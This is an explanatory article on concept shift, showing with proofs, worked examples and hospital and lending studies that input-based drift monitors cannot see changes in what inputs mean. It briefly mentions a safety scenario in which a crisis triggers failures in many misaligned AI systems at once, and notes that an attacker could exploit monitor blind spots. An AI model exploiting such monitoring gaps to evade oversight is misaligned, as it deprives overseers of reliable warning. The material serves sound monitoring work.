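# Concept shift that leaves model inputs looking normal during a crisis

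## Changed inputs, changed meanings, and the monitors that look for them

Concept shift is a change in the outcomes that follow from a given input. A model trained on past cases keeps receiving the same kinds of emails, orders or sensor readings, but acting on them now has different results. In covariate shift, by contrast, the inputs change but each one still leads to the same outcomes as before. Many of the monitors that companies attach to working models compare only inputs, so they can miss concept shift. In a war, a pandemic or a bank run, some of the harm might come through inputs that look normal.

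A supplier emails a manufacturer to ask for payment now, instead of on delivery, for next month's order. An AI agent that handles the manufacturer's accounts matches the message to the order and pays. In an ordinary month this costs the manufacturer a little interest and earns some goodwill. During a banking crisis, the supplier may be asking because nobody will lend to it any more, and it may go bankrupt before the goods ship. If it does, the manufacturer has neither the goods nor the cash, at a time when its own bank has stopped lending. The email's wording, sender, amount and layout are the same in both cases.

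Something close to this happened in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, which served much of the American technology industry, failed. A supplier's request to change its bank details is normally a warning sign, and HSBC's *Safeguarding your business against payment diversion fraud* (2021) tells companies to check directly with the supplier before acting on one. After the failure, an interviewee told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that honest vendors were scrambling to send the same request because their old accounts had become useless. Fraudsters were sending it too. The Texas Workforce Commission warned of criminals who posed as former customers of the bank and supplied their own account numbers. Because so many honest vendors now had reason to send the request, it was a much weaker sign of fraud. The inputs did not look entirely normal, though. The fraudulent emails cited the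 bank's collapse and arrived in growing numbers, so a monitor that counted such requests could have detected the increase.

### Two places where the world can change

X is the input, here the email with its sender and amount. Y is the outcome, or label, which records what turned out to be true of that input or what followed from it, such as whether the goods arrived. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of each outcome for a given input. Their product is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes the data completely, so any change in the data must be a change in P(X), P(Y|X), or both.

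Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) the same. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software toolkit for checking machine-learning data, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The fog does not change what counts as a truck, but the model saw few pictures like these in training. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a country rewriting its tax law, after which a taxpayer whose attributes have not changed may no longer be compliant. In pure concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays exactly the same.

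Invented numbers illustrate the extreme case. Suppose that one message in ten asks the manufacturer for early payment, both in normal times and in the crisis. The goods fail to arrive after one such payment in 200 in normal times and after one in ten in the crisis. P(X) has not changed, but the risk attached to these requests has grown twentyfold, while other messages mean what they did before. Webb and colleagues call such a local change subconcept drift, and their example is a new form of fraud that changes the odds only for the transactions it affects. Averages hide such changes, because payments for goods that never arrive rise only from one message in 2,000 to one in 100, and an agent that made no other mistakes would still be right 99% of the time.

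*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adopts a scheme from a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues that also includes label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common while the inputs that accompany each outcome stay the same. For example, an epidemic may bring in more patients with an illness whose symptoms have not changed. Label shift usually changes the overall mix of inputs too, because more patients arrive with those symptoms, so an input monitor has a change to detect.

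Terms for these shifts vary between sources, which can mislead buyers of monitoring software. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives the most common pair of names, virtual drift for a change in P(X) and real drift for a change in P(Y|X). Virtual drift is slightly broader than covariate shift because it covers any change in the inputs, including one that comes with a change of meaning. Researchers who work with tabular data, including Liu, Wang and colleagues in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), write X-shift and Y|X-shift. Webb and colleagues prefer class drift to real drift, and their "pure class drift" means the same as pure concept shift. "Concept drift" is the troublesome term because in DataEval it means a changed relation between inputs and labels with stable inputs, while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any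 change in the joint distribution. A tool that advertises concept drift detection may therefore only compare old inputs with new ones. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) covers such tools, which work without labels.

### How an input-based detector works

Banks monitor the inputs to their credit models because they have to wait to see outcomes. A bank's scorecard is a model that uses an applicant's attributes to estimate the chance of default, which usually means three missed payments within twelve months. If the bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it expects five defaults, but it can't check this until the year is over. A count far from five could mean that the bank now attracts different customers from those it used to build the scorecard, or that the same sort of customer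 has become riskier. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in the meantime, banks compare the attributes of current customers with those in the original data. This comparison can show that the bank has a different mix of customers, but not whether the same sort of customer has become riskier.

An input-based detector is any monitor built on that comparison. Its reference window is a sample of inputs from a period when the model worked, often the training data. Its current window is a recent sample, such as the last day's inputs or the last thousand. The detector computes a distance between the two samples, or runs a statistical test on them, and raises an alarm when the result crosses a threshold. It does not use outcomes. For such a detector, input novelty means any difference between the windows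 that it could register.

Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI, as the distance. They sort the values of a variable into bins, take the share q of the reference sample and the share p of the current sample that fall in each bin, and add up over the bins:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Both factors in each term are positive when a bin has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so no term is negative and growth in one bin cannot cancel shrinkage in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a large one.

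The manufacturer's mail needs only two bins, messages that ask for early payment and messages that do not. Suppose their reference shares are 10% and 90%. If a crisis doubles the requests to 20%, the bins contribute 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, and −0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.012. The PSI is 0.081, which counts as no substantial change under the rule of thumb. If the requests triple to 30%, the PSI is 0.27, which sets off an alarm. If they stay at 10%, as in the invented crisis above, the PSI is exactly zero, no matter how many suppliers fail while holding the manufacturer's money.

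Statisticians have criticized the rule of thumb because it doesn't account for the number of bins or the sample size. A significance test does account for sample size, but it can flag very small changes when samples are large. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard whose reference sample of 100,000 clients is 50% male, and a later sample of 100,000 that is 50.5% male. Their test gives a 0.15% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap, so a bank relying on the test would declare its clientele unstable, though the researchers think most practitioners would dismiss the change. The PSI for the same change is about 0.0001.

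That is a two-sample test, which estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ as much as the observed ones. The version du Pisanie and colleagues used, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the widest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. Because it examines one variable at a time, it can miss a change that appears only in the relationship between variables.

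Another method trains a classifier to tell reference inputs from current ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing on examples it wasn't trained on, it has found no difference between the two sets. If it does well, the inputs have changed, and the examples it classifies most confidently suggest how.

A third kind of detector tests the model's output scores, such as the probability it gives to "safe to pay". Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that this worked best among the methods they compared on two standard collections of small images. Every shift they tested changed the inputs, through noise, other alterations to the images or the removal of part of one class, so the result has no bearing on pure concept shift. Score monitoring has the advantage of ignoring changes that make no difference to the model's answers. According to DataEval's guide, however,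 it gives no sign when a model is confidently wrong. Because a fixed model computes its scores from its inputs, monitoring the scores is still a way of monitoring the inputs.

Detectors of this sort can still be useful. Werner and colleagues trained a model on the first 5,000 samples of a data set that records forest types alongside 54 measurements, then streamed the rest. Retraining whenever a Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector raised an alarm gave slightly better accuracy than retraining after every 5,000 samples, and it required half as many labels. This is one data set, but it shows that input monitoring helps only when changes in the inputs tend to coincide with changes the model needs to learn.

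### False alarms and the threshold

The false-alarm rate is how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. With a significance test, the operator sets this rate by choosing the significance level. At the usual level of 0.05, a test run once a day on stable data will raise about 18 false alarms a year. The rate rises with the number of variables tested. With twenty independent variables, each tested at 0.05, there will be at least one false alarm on 64% of days when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues use the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the twenty variables is tested at 0.0025. The correction also delays detection of a real change in any one variable.

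Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, control the false alarm rate by shuffling. They mix the two samples, randomly relabel the examples as "old" or "new" many times, and count how often the shuffled samples differ as much as the real ones do. For changes in P(X), this keeps false alarms to the chosen level. Their method also tests for changes in P(Y|X), which requires outcomes from both periods. The guarantee for that test is only approximate, because it depends on how well they estimate the relation between inputs and outcomes.

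By this definition an alarm over the half-point rise in male clients is not false, since the share really did move, but that distinction will hardly matter to whoever has to answer it. Data drift all the time and often harmlessly, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, so people who run monitors have good reason to make them less sensitive. One of DataEval's detectors treats any sample as though it held at most 75 examples, so that trivial differences in large batches do not trigger it. It responds only once the mean error it tracks has moved by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. To trigger a monitor, a crisis therefore has to change the inputs by more than the threshold that operators chose to limit alarms in ordinary weeks.

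### How much of a crisis such monitors would register

In a war, a pandemic, a bank run or a grid failure, how much of what goes wrong for the people who rely on AI systems would these monitors pick up? A result that Polo and colleagues use gives the question a precise form. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The divergence for the joint distribution splits exactly into two parts:

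KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

An input-based detector can measure only KL(X), which is zero under pure concept shift. The formula measures how much the data have changed, not how much harm the change does. Many new but harmless newsletters can raise KL(X) considerably, while a few ruinous payments barely change either term.

Du Pisanie and colleagues warn practitioners that a collections scorecard, which predicts who will repay a debt already in arrears, can pass its stability checks while the people it covers are struggling with higher inflation or interest rates, because the economic effects reach the scorecard with a delay. They give no measurements of this. Some systems may also have no monitor. In 2018 Rabanser and colleagues wrote that machine-learning pipelines rarely inspected incoming data for signs of shift. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute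 NIST, held three workshops for practitioners in 2025 and still found the monitoring of deployed AI systems fragmented. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, sets out the gaps and open questions.

Where monitors exist, there are three views of what they would detect in a crisis. The first is that a crisis can do much of its damage without any novel inputs, which is supported by a proof that no input-based detector can register a pure concept shift. The second is that crises disrupt what people buy, write and measure so much that the inputs will almost always give some warning, even if the worst harm comes from changed meaning. The third attributes the problem to hidden context, a condition in the world that affects outcomes but is not among the system's inputs. On this view, the early-payment email would be novel to an agent that also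 received news of the supplier's bank. Which view is right matters to anyone who automates invoice payments, and to a scenario from AI safety research in which a shock to society triggers failures in many misaligned AI systems at once.

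## The case that a crisis can pass unseen

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues point out in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that input-based detectors find concept shift only when the inputs also change, which is not guaranteed.

Inputs might hold steady in a crisis for ordinary reasons. A customer close to bankruptcy has reason to order as usual, because an odd order might prompt the seller to ask for cash up front. Stock-control software sends the same purchase order whenever a shelf runs low, regardless of the buyer's credit. Order forms have fields for the item, quantity and address, but none for whether the buyer's bank has stopped lending. These factors would matter most in the first days, before people changed their habits. They don't show that crises usually look like this, but they make it worth working through the extreme case, where P(X) stays exactly the same. In that case no input-based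 detector can help, and the proof is short.

### Why no calculation on the inputs can reveal the change

Any input-based detector computes one number, T = f(R, C), from its reference window R and its current window C. The function f can be arbitrarily complicated and may include random steps such as shuffling. The operator sets the alarm threshold so that false alarms occur at some rate α, say 5%.

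Now compare two possible versions of the same week. In one, nothing has happened. In the other, a crisis began just as the current window opened, and P(Y|X) changed while the inputs went on arriving exactly as they would have done anyway. R has the same distribution in both versions because it dates from before the crisis. C has the same distribution in both because the crisis left the inputs alone. T depends only on R, C and the recipe's own random numbers, so T has the same distribution in both versions as well. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore the same:

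Pr(alarm | crisis) = Pr(alarm | no crisis) = α

P(Y|X) does not appear in the derivation, so the chance of an alarm stays at 5% however far P(Y|X) shifts, even if the share of unpaid orders doubles or every customer defaults. An alarm that ignored the data and went off at random on 5% of days would be just as likely to catch the crisis.

An alarm during such a crisis is therefore no evidence of the crisis. Even if nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level has a 94% chance of raising at least one alarm in eight weeks, assuming that the days are independent. Someone who looks back on an eight-week crisis will almost certainly find an alarm, and may mistake a coincidence for a warning.

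The proof covers more than tests on raw inputs. A fixed model's predictions and confidence depend only on X, and so do explanation values, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input variables according to how much each contributed. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) mention earlier monitors built on them in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. An average of several such signals, or a vote among them, also depends only on X.

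Two fixed models that receive the same mix of inputs as before will disagree exactly as often as before, so their rate of disagreement cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves that mix unchanged. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, suggests that disagreement between models could reveal concept shift, but did not test the idea, and for fixed models it conflicts with the paper's own argument.

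Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) use a cleverer form of disagreement in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They train new classifiers to agree with the working model on old, labelled cases and to disagree with it wherever they can on new, unlabelled ones. If the new classifiers can disagree widely, the new cases probably lie outside what the model could learn from the old data. The classifiers learn from the new inputs but not from the new outcomes, so the proof still applies. Ginsberg and colleagues present their method only as a detector of covariate shift, and say that no other shift can be identified without outcomes.

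A more capable model has the same limitation. An AI agent that reasons at length about each order, but sees only the orders, will record suspicions as often during the crisis as before. Giving it the news would change the problem, because X would then include the news. The proof also doesn't cover a monitor that receives outcomes or can rely on extra assumptions about how inputs and outcomes move together.

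The proof requires the whole stream of inputs to behave as before, including how many arrive, when, and in what sequence, and this condition is easy to overlook. If the mix of orders stays the same but three times as many come in on Monday, or the large ones start arriving in clusters, a detector that tracks only the mix would miss the change, while one that counts orders by the hour might catch it.

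The condition can also fail later. If a credit model's inputs include each customer's record of late payments, the crisis will start to show up there once the first unpaid invoices fall due. The inputs look normal only until then, though the delay may be costly.

### A seller that ships on credit

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system to decide which orders to ship on credit. Its orders are 80% routine and 20% large. In normal times, 2% of routine orders and 10% of large ones go unpaid, and the system has learned those rates correctly. The goods cost the wholesaler 85% of their price, so it breaks even on a type of order when 15% go unpaid. The system ships any order with a predicted risk of nonpayment below 15%, so it ships everything.

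In the crisis, customers place the same orders in the same proportions, but 10% of routine orders and 30% of large ones now go unpaid. The overall rate is the average over the two types, weighted by their shares:

Before: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

During: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

If a routine order is worth $100 and a large one $500, the wholesaler's position changes like this:

| | Before | During |
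|---|---|---|
| Large orders as a share of all orders | 20% | 20% |
| PSI of the order mix | 0 | 0 |
| Mean predicted risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Approval rate | 100% | 100% |
| Orders that go unpaid | 3.6% | 14% |
| Profit per 1,000 orders | $15,400 | −$11,000 |

An input-based monitor can report only the first four rows, which in a real week would vary slightly by chance, as they did before the crisis. The last two rows depend on outcomes, so it can't report them. The best response would be to keep shipping routine orders but stop shipping large ones on credit, since the unpaid rate for large orders is now twice the break-even rate. That would bring in $4,000 per 1,000 orders received. But the system still predicts a 10% risk for large orders and approves them all.

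If the wholesaler handles 1,000 orders a week and gives customers eight weeks to pay, it will have locked in a loss of about $88,000 by the time the first invoices from the crisis fall due.

### A check on 1.37 million loans

Lenders wait even longer than the wholesaler for outcomes, 12 to 36 months according to Solozobov. Solozobov tested four input-based monitors on 1,370,742 loans made through the online lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored all the later ones. The monitors tracked the PSI of the borrowers' attributes, the PSI of the model's scores, how uncertain its predictions were, and how much its confidence had changed.

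Solozobov then altered the later data to imitate different kinds of shift. For covariate shift, Solozobov added random noise to borrowers' income, debt ratio and use of revolving credit, starting at 0.3 standard deviations in 2009 and reaching 2 by 2013. For pure concept shift, Solozobov left the attributes alone and switched the recorded outcome between repaid and defaulted for 3% of loans in 2009 and 25% from 2013 onwards. A mixed scenario combined the same noise with switched outcomes for 2% to 20% of loans.

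Pure concept shift left every monitor reading exactly unchanged in every year. The mixed scenario gave the same readings as the noise alone, so flipping up to a fifth of the outcomes had no effect on them. The noise raised the PSI of the attributes by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92. Solozobov reports the same pattern in a companion study of fraud detection in 590,540 online transactions.

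The result had to be zero unless the software had a bug, because none of the monitors received outcomes and flipping outcomes therefore couldn't change a reading. Solozobov calls it a "structural verification". It confirms that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but it isn't a finding about lending, and it can't show how common such shifts are, because Solozobov created them. The paper is also a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its covariate scenario isn't a pure covariate shift, as Solozobov acknowledges, because adding noise to a borrower's income while keeping the recorded outcome also changes the relation between the two.

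The undamaged data are better evidence about real conditions, and they partly support the view that input monitors respond to upheaval. The PSI of borrowers' attributes was above 0.5, twice the usual alarm threshold, in every year from 2009. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors exceeded their thresholds. The mix of Lending Club's borrowers had plainly changed since 2008, and a bank would normally have rebuilt its model long before 2018.

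But PSI was a poor measure of the damage. Between 2013 and 2015 the default rate rose from 16% to 20%, while the PSI of the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.62 and that of the attributes from 1.89 to 1.44. The falling PSI might have looked like a return to normal.

A monitor that is already in alarm also gives little new information when something else goes wrong. In the 2013 data, flipping the outcomes of a random quarter of loans would raise the default rate from 16% to about 33%, but the operator would see the same four alarms as before.

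### Changes that reach the inputs and still go unnoticed

Even when the inputs do change, a detector may miss it. Many detectors reduce each case to one number, such as the model's confidence, and very different cases can give the same number. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves a general version of this for a family of monitors that score each case and accumulate evidence of change over time. If the distribution of scores stays the same, the monitor behaves as though nothing had happened, however far the underlying data have moved. An earlier paper, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), constructs an example from two bell-shaped variables. When their averages move along one particular line, even a massive shift leaves the scores unchanged. Solozobov cites this as a case in which the inputs stay the same, but their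 averages do move, and the monitor misses the shift.

Only bad luck or a skilful attacker would place a crisis exactly in such a blind spot. Ordinary misses are more common, and Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) measured some of them in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. A fully unsupervised detector never uses outcomes, even during setup. The researchers found 61 publications on such detectors and rejected 51, most often because the method needed outcomes or was described too loosely to program. They dropped three of the remaining ten detectors for being too slow or too dependent on chance. They then ran the other seven, under many settings, on 11 streams of real data, including electricity, weather and poker hands.

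The detectors could be scored directly on only one of the 11 streams, because the others lacked known change times with stable periods in between. That stream holds 52,848 measurements of insects in a trap, arranged so that the temperature jumps five times. Temperature is a hidden context, meaning that it is not among the recorded features, but it affects how fast the insects beat their wings, so each jump changes the inputs. The test therefore favoured input-based detectors.

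Lukats and colleagues scored drift detectors by dividing the average time between false alarms by the average delay in detecting a change, then multiplying by the share of changes detected. The Discriminative Drift Detector, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, scored highest at 104.6, three times the runner-up's score. It raised a false alarm only about once in 20,700 measurements and took 92 measurements on average to react to the changes it detected, but it missed three of the five changes.

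The runner-up, a statistical test that checks one variable at a time, caught all five after an average of 146 measurements and raised a false alarm about every 4,900 measurements. One other detector caught all five but raised twice as many false alarms. The remaining four missed one or two. These figures come from the best settings for each detector, which the researchers could pick only because they knew the right answers. An operator in a crisis would have to choose the settings beforehand.

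For the other ten streams, the researchers used indirect measures instead, mainly the accuracy of a classifier that is reset after each alarm. They found that this measure favours detectors that raise alarms often, while an alternative, improvement per alarm, favours those that rarely do. The results on those streams therefore can't show how many real changes the detectors missed.

Lukats and colleagues also built two artificial streams with 30 changes in each, because most artificial streams in standard toolkits change only the rule that assigns the labels, which detectors of this kind cannot pick up. In the new streams, the inputs changed too. Five of the seven detectors caught every change in one stream and six caught every change in the other, again at their best settings.

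That is a sensible way to compare input-based detectors, but it does not test them on pure concept shift. Lukats and colleagues assume that these detectors cannot detect it.

### When the inputs change a little

The proof covers the case where P(X) stays exactly the same, which never happens in practice because some customers will order a little more in a crisis and some a little less. It still matters when the change is small, because a detector's chance of an alarm rises gradually from the false-alarm rate as the inputs change. A small change therefore makes an alarm only slightly more likely.

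Suppose that the crisis turns one of the wholesaler's orders in every hundred from routine to large, at random, and leaves the rest alone. The share of large orders goes from 20% to 21%. In a window of ten orders there is a 90% chance that none of them is an altered one. The detector then receives exactly the window it would have received without the crisis, and responds in exactly the same way. So the crisis can add at most ten percentage points to the chance of an alarm, whatever the detector computes. In general, if a crisis alters a share δ of the inputs, the detector's power, meaning its chance of raising an alarm when there has been a change, obeys

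power ≤ α + nδ

where n is the number of inputs in the window. As δ shrinks to zero, the limit slides down to α, which is the result for pure concept shift.

For long windows this limit is too generous to be much use. If the inputs are independent of one another, a tighter one uses KL(X), the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that belongs to the inputs:

power ≤ α + √(n × KL(X) / 2)

When the share of large orders moves from 20% to 21%, KL(X) is about 0.0003. With 1,000 orders and a 5% false-alarm rate, no detector can have more than a 44% chance of raising an alarm. A standard test does much worse. If the wholesaler knows its usual share exactly, the test raises an alarm 7% of the time when the share is 20.5%, 13% at 21%, 36% at 22% and 87% at 24%.

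Tan and colleagues at American Express found the same gradual pattern in simulations with 100 variables. They raised the average of every variable by between 0.01 and 0.04 standard deviations and ran several detectors at a false-alarm level of 5%. One detector, which compares the data in batches, did no better than chance on the smallest shifts, missing 96% of them. It missed 85%, 25% and 1% as the shift grew.

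These shifts are much easier to detect with more data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each variable missed none of them when it had 87,900 samples per window. In a later run with 5,000, it missed 91% of the smallest shifts and 48% of the next smallest. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that handle very large volumes of data, such as a payment network, which might detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point within minutes.

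The wholesaler would need about 10,000 orders, or ten weeks of trade, to have a 70% chance of detecting a rise in the share of large orders from 20% to 21%. A test that sensitive would also flag ordinary seasonal changes of the same size. A fixed threshold on the PSI would not, but the PSI at 21% is only 0.0006. The share of large orders would have to rise to about 43% for the PSI to reach 0.25, however much data the wholesaler collected.

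The wholesaler would also learn very little from detecting the small change in the order mix. At the old unpaid rates, one more large order in every hundred would raise the unpaid share from 3.6% to 3.7%. At the crisis rates, the share rises to 14.2%. The detector can register only the change in mix, which accounts for the first increase, so its alarm would give little reason to stop shipping.

Whether the inputs stay exactly the same therefore matters less than whether they change enough for a detector to pick up, which is an empirical question. Lending Club's borrowers changed enough to keep the PSI above 0.5 for a decade. Hospital records from the pandemic provide a more direct test.

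## The case that a crisis disturbs the inputs

The proof that no input-based detector can register a pure concept shift assumes that the inputs arrive exactly as they would have without the crisis. People who expect crises to disturb the inputs think this assumption almost never holds. Most inputs come from people, and a crisis changes what people do. A customer who can no longer borrow is less likely to pay a wholesaler for an order, but he may also order less, ask for longer to pay, or stop writing to the wholesaler. The lockdowns of 2020 changed what a fever was likely to mean, but they also kept people with sprained ankles away from hospitals and changed electricity demand.

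On this view a detector can be useful because whatever changes P(Y|X) usually changes P(X) too. Developers of unsupervised detectors rely on this.

How strongly an alarm indicates a crisis depends on the chance of an alarm during a crisis divided by the chance of one in ordinary times. Under pure concept shift this ratio is 1, so an alarm is no evidence of a crisis. If a detector goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks and 80% of crisis weeks, the ratio is 16, and an alarm should raise a 1% estimate of the chance that a crisis has begun to about 14%. The ratio also drops towards 1 if the detector is in alarm most of the time.

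Hospitals are a good place to check this because emergency department staff know within hours or days whether a patient was admitted. Researchers can therefore compare how much a model's inputs changed during the COVID-19 pandemic with how much worse its predictions became.

### Fewer walk-ins at Southampton

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues studied 82,402 adult visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained a model on the first 40,309 visits to predict whether a patient would be admitted. It used what staff knew when they first assessed the patient, including age, means of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and medical history.

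The onset of the pandemic changed these inputs a great deal. Far fewer people walked in, and fewer came with wounds, head injuries or limb problems. The patients who came were older on average, and doctors admitted a larger share of them. Staff also recorded vital signs for more patients than before.

The model's performance fell slightly after the national lockdown of 23 March 2020. Duckworth and colleagues measured it by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random patient who was not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.856 on visits between the end of its training data and the lockdown, and 0.826 on the 4,726 visits after that. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

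The timing gives some support to using inputs as an early warning. In the first weeks of March, the mix of patients and the department's procedures had already changed, but the weekly AUROC had not measurably fallen. A hospital that monitored the model's inputs would have had a reason to check the model before its performance fell.

Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether covariate shift or concept shift caused the later fall, since either would produce one. A model can easily rank a patient with a cut finger below one with heart failure. When people with cut fingers stay at home, the remaining comparisons are harder and the AUROC drops, even if each remaining patient's chance of admission has not changed. The AUROC would also drop if doctors began admitting patients they used to send home, or sending home patients they used to admit. The researchers say their method cannot formally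 detect concept drift.

An input's meaning and its frequency can change together, as they did in the hospital's records. At first the department had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered many patients under vague headings such as "unwell adult". The heading was old, but in April 2020 it often meant an illness that had not existed when the model was trained. Staff were also using it much more, so a monitor that compared how often each heading occurred could have detected the change.

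Such signals are hard to interpret, though. Duckworth and colleagues used Shapley values to track how much each input contributed to the predictions, and suggested that a rise in breathing rate's contribution could give early warning of a new disease. That contribution peaked in March 2020, but it had also peaked from December 2019, which they attributed to the flu season. The hospital could not have distinguished the new disease from an ordinary winter using this measure alone.

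### A detector that registered the pandemic in X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran a drift detector across the start of the pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that looks for 14 kinds of finding. The detector reduced each image to 512 numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and ran a two-sample test comparing 500 recent images with 500 older ones. Each set came from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the two periods.

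The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with some delay. The model's AUROC stayed roughly constant throughout.

The detector was not especially sensitive. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues increased the proportion of men among the patients. With 500 images in each sample, the detector missed the change however many men they added. With 4,000 images, it needed an increase of 40%. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase for patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The pandemic must therefore have altered the X-rays considerably for the detector to raise an alarm from only 500 images.

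The AUROC stayed steady, but it was measured against labels that a program extracted from the radiologists' written reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a change in the patients can distort such labels. If the program made new kinds of mistakes in the spring of 2020, the steady AUROC could have hidden a real decline in performance.

They also propose a modest use for the alarm. Checking a model's findings by hand is expensive, so many hospitals do it rarely, and an alarm can show when another check is due. Input monitoring can even correct a check that a hospital already does. In a simplified version of their example, a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because those were the proportions when it started. The check finds an error rate of about 11%. If nine patients in ten are now women, the true rate is 19%, but the monthly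 check still finds 11%.

### Good rankings and bad bed counts

The longest of these hospital records covers all 589,310 visits to one emergency department in the Perth area of Western Australia from 2016 to 2023. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the first two years to predict admission, then tested it on each of the next 24 quarters without retraining.

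Some inputs shifted much more than others. The PSI of the presenting complaint, the reason a patient gives for coming, was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The PSI of the vital signs stayed below 0.01 for all six years, although heart and breathing rates drifted up slightly. The time since a patient's last visit responded most to events. Its PSI was between 0.1 and 0.25 in 2018 and 2019 and above 0.25 in most quarters after 2020, because people were coming back more often.

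The AUROC improved from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 afterwards, but the bed error worsened from 0.04 to an average of 7.42 beds a day. Williams and colleagues calculate this error by comparing the sum of a day's predicted admission probabilities with the number of patients admitted. The average error was about 12% of the roughly 62 patients admitted each day. Some increase was likely, since a model's average prediction usually fits its training data. But the error also varied across later quarters, from 0.47 beds in the best to 13.1 in the worst.

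An AUROC can rise while the forecast of beds gets worse, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients a day with a predicted 10% chance of admission and 100 with a predicted 50% chance, and so prepares 60 beds. The real chances then fall to 5% and 47%. Only 52 patients need a bed, eight fewer than the hospital prepared for, but the AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.77 because the two groups have become easier to tell apart. The inputs in this invented case do not change, so it is a pure concept shift, and a hospital that watched only its inputs and the AUROC would think the model was working as well as before or even better.

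Williams and colleagues think that changes in two of the real inputs near Perth, the presenting complaint and the time since the last visit, partly explain the decline. All the measures were worst in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining every six months on all the data so far cut the average bed error to 4.02, and retraining every quarter cut it to 4.48, but the error kept growing under both schedules.

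### Who noticed at Michigan

The best-known failure of a hospital AI system in the pandemic involved a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the health-record software company Epic and used in many American hospitals, scores patients for their risk and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned the alerts off because nurses had complained that there were too many.

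Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the hospitals' combined number of patients a day fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

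The nurses noticed, and neither Wong and colleagues nor the hospital's own account of the episode mentions an automatic monitor. A monitor might not have helped much. A PSI calculated on the share of patients with an alert is about 0.10 three weeks after the first case and 0.14 a week later, which is only a small change by the usual rule of thumb. A significance test would have done better, but with more false alarms. The share had already risen from 9.4% to 10.6% in the week after the first case, and a difference that large would occur by chance roughly 0.5% of the time if the patients are treated as independent.

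The nurses also had information that no input-based detector has. They knew there was a pandemic, and they could look at the patient. When the model flagged someone who did not seem to have sepsis, they had something close to an outcome within minutes. But they complained about the number of alerts, which a monitor could have counted.

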